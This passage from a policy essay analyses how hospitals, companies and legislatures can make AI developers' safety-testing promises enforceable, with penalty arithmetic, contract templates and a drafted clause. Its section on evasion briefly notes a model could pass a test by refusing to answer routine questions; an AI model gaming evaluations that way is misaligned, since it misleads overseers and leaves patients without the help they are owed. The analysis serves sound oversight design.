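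Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments to SB 53 that narrowed who the law protects. Lawmakers removed contractors, for example, so the law may not protect an outside tester who sees a developer delete a bad result. The hospital's contract can extend protection to outside testers: "The developer does not punish any employee, contractor or evaluator for reporting a suspected breach of this contract to the customer or a public authority."

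### When breaking a promise pays

Even a breach that is easy to prove may be worth committing. If *G* is what a developer gains from the breach, *F* is the penalty and *q* is the chance of having to pay it, the penalty deters a developer that cares only about money if

$$qF>G$$

Suppose a developer has promised to run a test that would delay a major model's release by a week, and the delay would cost $50 million. The highest penalty in Illinois's SB 315 is $3 million, so the developer would save $47 million by skipping the test, even if it were certain to pay that penalty.

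The developer pays a penalty only if somebody discovers the breach, the attorney general sues, and the state wins. If the chances of these are 50%, 40% and 75%, the developer has a 15% chance of paying. The table compares the maximum penalty for a single violation under three laws, assuming a 15% chance of payment under each and a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Expected cost at a 15% chance |
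|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | $150,000 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | $3 million | $450,000 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | $600 million | $90 million |

If delay costs the developer $50 million a week, Illinois's expected penalty equals the cost of about an hour and a half of delay. Only the EU's maximum fine would deter this developer, because it grows with the company's revenue. But regulators don't always impose the maximum, and the developer would still be better off breaking its promise if the fine were below about $333 million.

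The total penalty also depends on how a court counts violations. California's suit against OpenAI seeks up to $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the maximum would be $400,000. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for every person who read a misleading statement, and a million people had read it, the maximum would be $5 billion. A legislature can make a small penalty much more effective by stating that every day of a continuing breach is a separate violation.

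California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. That would reduce the incentive to violate, but a developer that gains $50 million and has a 15% chance of losing it still expects to keep $42.5 million. To remove the incentive, the court would have to add a penalty of about $283 million.

Lost business may matter more than any of these penalties. Customers can leave as soon as a breach becomes public, without waiting for a court. If *d* is the chance of that happening and *L* is the value of the lost contracts and reputation, the condition becomes

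$$dL+qF>G$$

With a 50% chance of exposure and Illinois's expected penalty of $450,000, the breach would be unprofitable only if the developer expected to lose about $99 million in profit when customers found out. Suppose 200 hospitals each bring it $250,000 in profit a year. If 80 of them left and would otherwise have stayed for five years, it would lose $100 million, just above that threshold. Better detection lowers the loss needed, to about $62 million at an 80% chance of exposure.

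However, those 80 hospitals might not leave, because changing suppliers takes work. They would also have no obviously better supplier to switch to if OpenAI is right that every major lab has the same problem with its agents.

Higher penalties also need reliable proof, because a developer that expects to pay whether or not it runs the test has little reason to run it. With the $600 million fine, a developer that skipped the test has a 15% chance of paying. If a developer that ran the test had a 7% chance of being fined by mistake, running it would lower the risk by only eight percentage points. That would reduce the expected fine by $48 million, and skipping the test would again be cheaper than running it.

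The hospitals may be able to deter a breach of their own contracts more cheaply. In an earlier example, a developer saved $2 million in repairs by falsely reporting a pass. If 200 hospitals each withheld $20,000 until an evaluator they had chosen confirmed the result, the developer would have $4 million at stake. The developer could not collect that money without the evaluator's report, so the deterrent would work even if no hospital sued.

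## One commitment written as a contract clause, a company policy and a legal requirement

The hospitals could adapt some of these terms from model contracts that governments and lawyers publish for buying AI. Public bodies in the EU can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that does not represent the Commission's official position. In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* covers AI that runs on the seller's or a cloud company's servers, as the hospital's model does. The Society for Computers and Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023), written with English law in mind, print terms that favor the supplier alongside terms that favor the customer. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US public agencies, publishes a template vendor agreement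 and an AI FactSheet, a form on which vendors describe their systems.

| Template | Term | What a buyer without model access could check |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | The supplier tests the system before delivery against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | Whether signed test reports arrived and show a pass |
| European Commission | The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification | Whether the supplier let the auditor in |
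| Digital Transformation Agency | The seller uses only an underlying model that the buyer has approved | Almost nothing, without technical proof |
| Digital Transformation Agency | The buyer has its own control for stopping the system | Everything, by using the control |
| Digital Transformation Agency | The seller delivers a plan for curing a fault within five days of the buyer's request | The date and contents of the plan |
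| Society for Computers and Law, customer's version | The supplier keeps earlier versions and goes back to one if the customer asks | Whether the answers change back |
| Society for Computers and Law, customer's version | A supplier that has not kept its test records must disprove whatever they would have shown | Whether the records exist |
| GovAI Coalition | The vendor answers 23 questions, some of them about performance and outside evaluations | Whether the answers contain any results |

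### What the templates leave open

None of these terms includes a passing score. The Commission's clauses have an annex for accuracy, but it contains only an instruction to describe the required level. Australia's detailed testing clause is optional. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) model clauses* (2025) summarizes an earlier Australian set that requires the seller's testing to identify hallucinations, but the summary mentions no acceptable rate. The Society for Computers and Law's customer version requires a test for discrimination before installation and leaves the parties to decide what happens if the system fails. A hospital that signed any of these without adding the missing terms would have a promise of testing but no way to tell whether the model had passed.

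Vendors rarely fill such gaps voluntarily. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed FactSheets and found that 21 reported no performance results. Of those 21, 18 referred to a metric without giving a number. Another vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which a buyer can't interpret without knowing the questions. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset. The sample is small, and vendors may tell buyers more in private than in a document competitors can read. But the coalition mainly reviews FactSheets for completeness, so a vendor can satisfy it without disclosing any scores. The Federation of American Scientists wants US states to make fact sheets a condition of winning and renewing contracts. That would produce more fact sheets, but states would also have to require numerical results.

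The Commission's clauses are much stronger on audits. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. The buyer can send an independent auditor and publish the conclusions, which would help other customers. The buyer pays the auditor and the supplier's reasonable costs, but doesn't have to cover the supplier's costs if the audit finds that the supplier broke its obligations. If the supplier then misses the deadline for repairs set in the audit report, it is automatically in default. The clauses don't expressly let the auditor run new tests on the model, so the hospital would need to add that.

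The hospital might also start from the wrong EU template. Its drafting tool is probably not high-risk, and the Commission's lighter version, which is meant for such tools, has no default terms on compliance and audit, according to Sanchez-Graells in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*. IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* likewise finds the detailed audit terms only in the high-risk version. The Society for Computers and Law's supplier version gives the audit right to the supplier, who may inspect how the customer uses the product.

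The same supplier version lets the supplier update the system without notice. The Australian template requires approval before a change that would take the underlying model outside the buyer's requirements, and it lists the model's country of origin, its ownership and the location of data. A hospital that wants to control versions should add the file hash to that list. The template lets the hospital end the contract if it refuses a change, but the nurses would then lose the tool, so the right to go back to an earlier version is more useful.

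The best repair term also comes from the Australian template, which treats a fault as fixed only when the buyer confirms the repair in writing after its own checks. But the template doesn't include a test for deciding whether the fault is fixed, and without one a hospital would have little basis for confirming or refusing.

### What vendors refuse

Buyers often have to negotiate up from much weaker terms. LexisNexis' *AI clauses* warns that suppliers' standard terms may give customers little or no protection. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* reports that standard agreements for online AI products frequently disclaim any warranty of accuracy. The firm's lawyers report that sophisticated buyers are asking for performance warranties, audit rights and liability tied to results, and that vendors are resisting some of these. They also see more deals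 with accuracy thresholds and a duty to repair.

Vendors may also refuse to cover claims that arise from biased or inaccurate answers, according to the National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026). The article suggests using that refusal to bargain for error detection or human review. That could be a good trade for the hospital, because a pharmacist who catches a wrong dose protects the patient, while an indemnity only pays afterwards. The article also recommends audit rights, but these are for security and data processing, so a hospital that copied the wording would have no clear right to see the test records.

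Ward and Smith's *Contract Architecture* advises that a customer may have to rely on the vendor's warranties, because it may be impossible to verify that outputs are accurate or free of bias. But the customer still has to prove in court that a warranty was false. That is easier if the vendor warrants a limit on dangerous answers to a defined set of questions than if it warrants general accuracy.

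These are lawyers' impressions of their own market, and none of the articles reports how many vendors refused a term. Some refusals are unavoidable, because a supplier that builds on another company's model can't give an auditor access that it doesn't have.

### The contract clause

The hospital's original clause was a single sentence. A version that an outsider can check is much longer, even with the technical details in annexes:

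1. The developer answers the hospital's requests only with the model file, filters, system prompt, tools and settings in Annex A, which gives the file's hash. Each month the evaluator re-runs 200 of the hospital's recorded questions on that file and reports any answer the file could not have produced.
2. Before nurses use a new model file, and every six months afterwards, the evaluator gives the model 3,000 patient messages that the developer has not seen. Annex B defines a dangerous answer and fixes the grading.
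3. The model passes if it gives no more than 20 dangerous answers. After a failure, the developer has two more attempts in the next six months, with the same file or a new one and a limit of 18.
4. A committee of customers appoints the evaluator for three years and pays its full fee before testing begins. The developer gives the evaluator the access listed in Annex C.
5. Before each test, the evaluator enters the hashes of the model file and the questions in a register that the hospital can read. It adds every result, including those of unfinished tests, and publishes the questions when it stops using them.
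6. If a model in service fails, the developer blocks answers on the subject that the evaluator names within two business days. It has 30 days to repair the fault.
7. The block ends when the model passes a new full test and a closing test of 600 new messages on that subject, with no more than two dangerous answers. The model must also answer at least 95% as many routine questions as before.
8. The evaluator sends each result to the hospital and the developer at the same time. The developer gives 30 days' notice of any change to Annex A, and reports a serious incident at any customer within 72 hours after a report reaches its incident address or its monitoring records one. Each month its head of safety signs a list of all changes, failed tests and serious incidents, or confirms that there were none.
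9. If the developer misses the 30-day deadline, it returns the hospital to the last version that passed. The hospital withholds $20,000 of the yearly fee until the evaluator confirms that the developer kept this clause.

Developers will object that 30 days' notice would delay an urgent security repair. The parties could let such a repair go live at once if the model file stays the same, the developer tells the hospital that day, and the evaluator runs a shorter test of 300 messages within five business days.

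### The company policy

In a safety policy, the developer makes the promise to everyone, so the wording has to work without annexes that only a customer can read:

"Before we offer a model for drafting replies to patients, and every six months afterwards, an outside evaluator tests the exact model file on 3,000 medication messages that we have not seen. We publish the file's hash, the evaluator's name and its terms of appointment. The model passes if it gives at most 20 dangerous answers, as defined in the evaluator's published method. The evaluator publishes every result, including those of unfinished tests, within 20 business days of starting the test. If a model in use fails, we announce this within 72 hours and withdraw it from this use within five business days. We offer it again only after it passes a test on new messages. If we miss a deadline, we refund that month's fees to every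 affected customer. We publish any change to this commitment at least 60 days before it takes effect, and no change applies to a test that has already begun."

Most frontier safety policies cover only catastrophic risks, so a promise about drug doses would be unusual in one. The same form would work equally well for a promise about cyberattacks, with a different test and score. The refund gives customers a reason to watch the deadlines, but a customer that wants to be sure of getting it should copy the paragraph into its contract.

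### The legal requirement

A legislature can compel testing by developers that would never have promised it:

1. No provider may supply an AI system for drafting replies to patients until a notified body has certified its model file and settings. The certificate gives the file's hash.
2. The health authority assigns the notified body. The provider pays a fixed fee to the authority, whatever the result.
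3. The notified body gives the system 3,000 unseen messages from the authority's question bank. The system passes if it gives no more than 20 dangerous answers, as the authority defines them.
4. Within 20 business days of starting, the notified body enters the hash, date and result of every attempt in a public register.
5. A certificate lasts 12 months and ends earlier if the provider changes the model file or the system fails a repeat test.
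6. The provider informs the authority and every customer of a failed test or serious incident within 72 hours after learning of it. It suspends the affected use within two business days.
7. The provider may resume that use only after the system passes a test on new messages. For each day of unlawful supply, it pays up to 0.01% of its worldwide yearly revenue.

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum penalty would be $2 million a day. The requirement goes well beyond current EU law, which probably doesn't treat a drafting tool as high-risk. A single test would also suit some hospitals poorly. A children's hospital, for example, could write its own questions into a contract, but under this law it would have to accept the authority's question bank.

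### Who could check each part

The costs in the table are rough estimates for the hospital's case.

| Element | Contract clause | Company policy | Legal requirement | What remains a matter of trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The evaluator, in a few hours a month | Anyone can read the hash in minutes, but can't match it to the service | The authority, by inspecting the service for a day or more | That the listed file answers every request |
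| Test | Any pharmacist, in about a day, once the questions are public | Anyone, in minutes, but only that a test took place | The authority, from its own question bank | That questions still in use resemble patients' messages |
| Passing score | The hospital, in minutes | Anyone, in minutes | Anyone, in minutes | That the grading was right, unless someone spends about $7,500 to repeat it |
| Tester | The customers' committee, which appoints it | Anyone, from the published terms | The authority, which assigns it | That the tester is careful and impartial |
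| Disclosure | The hospital, from the register | Anyone, from the evaluator's reports | Anyone, from the public register | That no test is missing |
| Trigger | The hospital, by comparing two numbers | Anyone, in the same way | Anyone, in the same way | That the score reflects the danger to patients |
| Deadline | The hospital, by asking a few questions on the blocked subject | Any customer, by trying to use the model | Any customer, by trying the suspended use | That the developer didn't know of the fault earlier |
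| Notice | The hospitals, by comparing their records for a few hours a month | Anyone, for failed tests and policy changes | The authority, by searching the provider's records | That no incident stayed inside the company |
| Remedy | The hospital, which already holds the $20,000 | Customers, who might spend $200,000 suing for a refund | The authority, at public expense | That the authority acts |

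The policy is the easiest to read and the hardest to enforce. The law does more for the public than the contract does, because patients can read the register and the authority can search the developer's records. But the authority has to choose to use those powers, whereas the hospital can withhold payment without anyone's permission.

### Five ways to get around the contract

The words "only with the model file" make it a breach for the developer to quietly change the model, and the monthly re-run of 200 questions can expose such a change. Suppose the developer sends one request in 1,000 to a cheaper model. One month's sample would have about an 18% chance of including an answer from that model, and a year's samples would have about a 91% chance, so very rare substitutions could go unnoticed for months. The evaluator would also have to recognize the other model's answers, which so far only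 a prototype can do.

Running the test until the model passes is harder, because the evaluator holds the questions and the register includes "every result, including those of unfinished tests". Without the limit on attempts, the developer could keep submitting almost identical files as new models, and a model with a 1% failure rate would have about a 30% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. With three attempts and the stricter limit after the first, its chance is about 6%. A model with a 0.5% failure rate would fail all three full tests only about 0.3% of the time, so the limit on attempts does little harm to an honest developer.

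The signed monthly list makes a late notice harder to hide. Suppose another hospital reports a serious incident on May 4 and the developer tells nobody else until June 20. The developer has missed the 72-hour deadline, and in early June its head of safety must either list the incident or sign a false statement. If the list omits the incident, the hospital that reported it can expose the omission. An incident that only the developer knows about could stay hidden much longer.

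If the developer trains the model on the failed questions, the repair will fail on the "600 new messages". The words "the subject that the evaluator names" are just as important. Suppose the model gives wrong doses for patients with kidney disease. If the developer could choose the subject, it could define the fault as a problem with one painkiller. The closing test would then cover only that painkiller, and the model could pass while still giving wrong doses of every other drug. The rule on routine questions catches a model that would otherwise pass by refusing to answer.

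The failure most likely to go undetected is an evaluator who favors the developer. The committee appoints and pays the evaluator, so the developer can't use the fee to buy leniency. But an evaluator may still hope for a job with the developer, and the hospitals may prefer a pass because their nurses like the tool. If the model gives 30 dangerous answers and the evaluator overlooks half of them, the reported count is 15, which passes comfortably. If a second pharmacist re-graded 200 of the answers marked safe, the chance of finding even one dangerous answer would be only 63%, and one could be an honest mistake. Re-grading all 3,000 answers would settle whether the count was right, but it would cost as much as the original grading. An evaluator could also choose easy questions, which outsiders would discover only when the evaluator published them.

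### When the buyer is small

A clinic that sends 100 replies a month has little chance of getting this clause on its own. The evaluator in the earlier example costs $400,000 a year, probably far more than the clinic pays for the model. The developer also has good reason to refuse separate tests for each customer. If 200 customers each demanded a 3,000-message test twice a year, the developer would have to answer 1.2 million test messages a year and might have to keep dozens of old versions running.

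Even very large buyers meet resistance. In April the Coalition for Government Procurement (2026) called the US government's draft AI clause overly broad and warned that burdensome terms can drive companies out of the market. A clinic that lost its only willing supplier would have no alternative. Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or cause them to fail.

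If 200 customers share the evaluator, as in the earlier example, the cost falls to $2,000 a year for each of them. Using the same clause also helps the developer, because one test and one approved version can serve every customer.

Public agencies can also use another buyer's bargaining power. Pavilion's *GovAI Coalition Contract Hub* collects AI contracts that agencies can copy or "piggyback" on, which means buying under terms that another agency negotiated. This helps only if the first agency insisted on testing. A private clinic could ask a purchasing group to negotiate for it, but members that care mostly about price may give up the testing terms for a discount.

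Public audits are a weaker substitute, because the ones that Illinois will require won't cover drug doses.

The clinic can also test the product before relying on it. The Open Contracting Partnership (2026) recommends a paid pilot before full deployment. If a pharmacist checked 200 replies during a two-month pilot and found no dangerous ones, the clinic could be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous replies was below about 1.5%. That result would no longer apply once the developer changed the model, so the clinic still needs notice of changes.

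With 100 replies a month, the clinic may be able to afford to have a pharmacist check every one. At two minutes per reply and $75 an hour, this would cost $250 a month, or $3,000 a year. Checking every reply protects patients even if the developer breaks every promise, provided the pharmacist doesn't start approving replies out of habit. The clinic would pay less for its share of the common test, but the test allows some dangerous answers, and only a person reading the replies can stop those from reaching patients.

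A clinic that can add only one sentence to its contract could use this one: "The developer sends this customer every test result and notice that it sends to any other customer using the same model." This adds almost no work for the developer, and it gives the clinic any test results and notices that a larger hospital has negotiated to receive.
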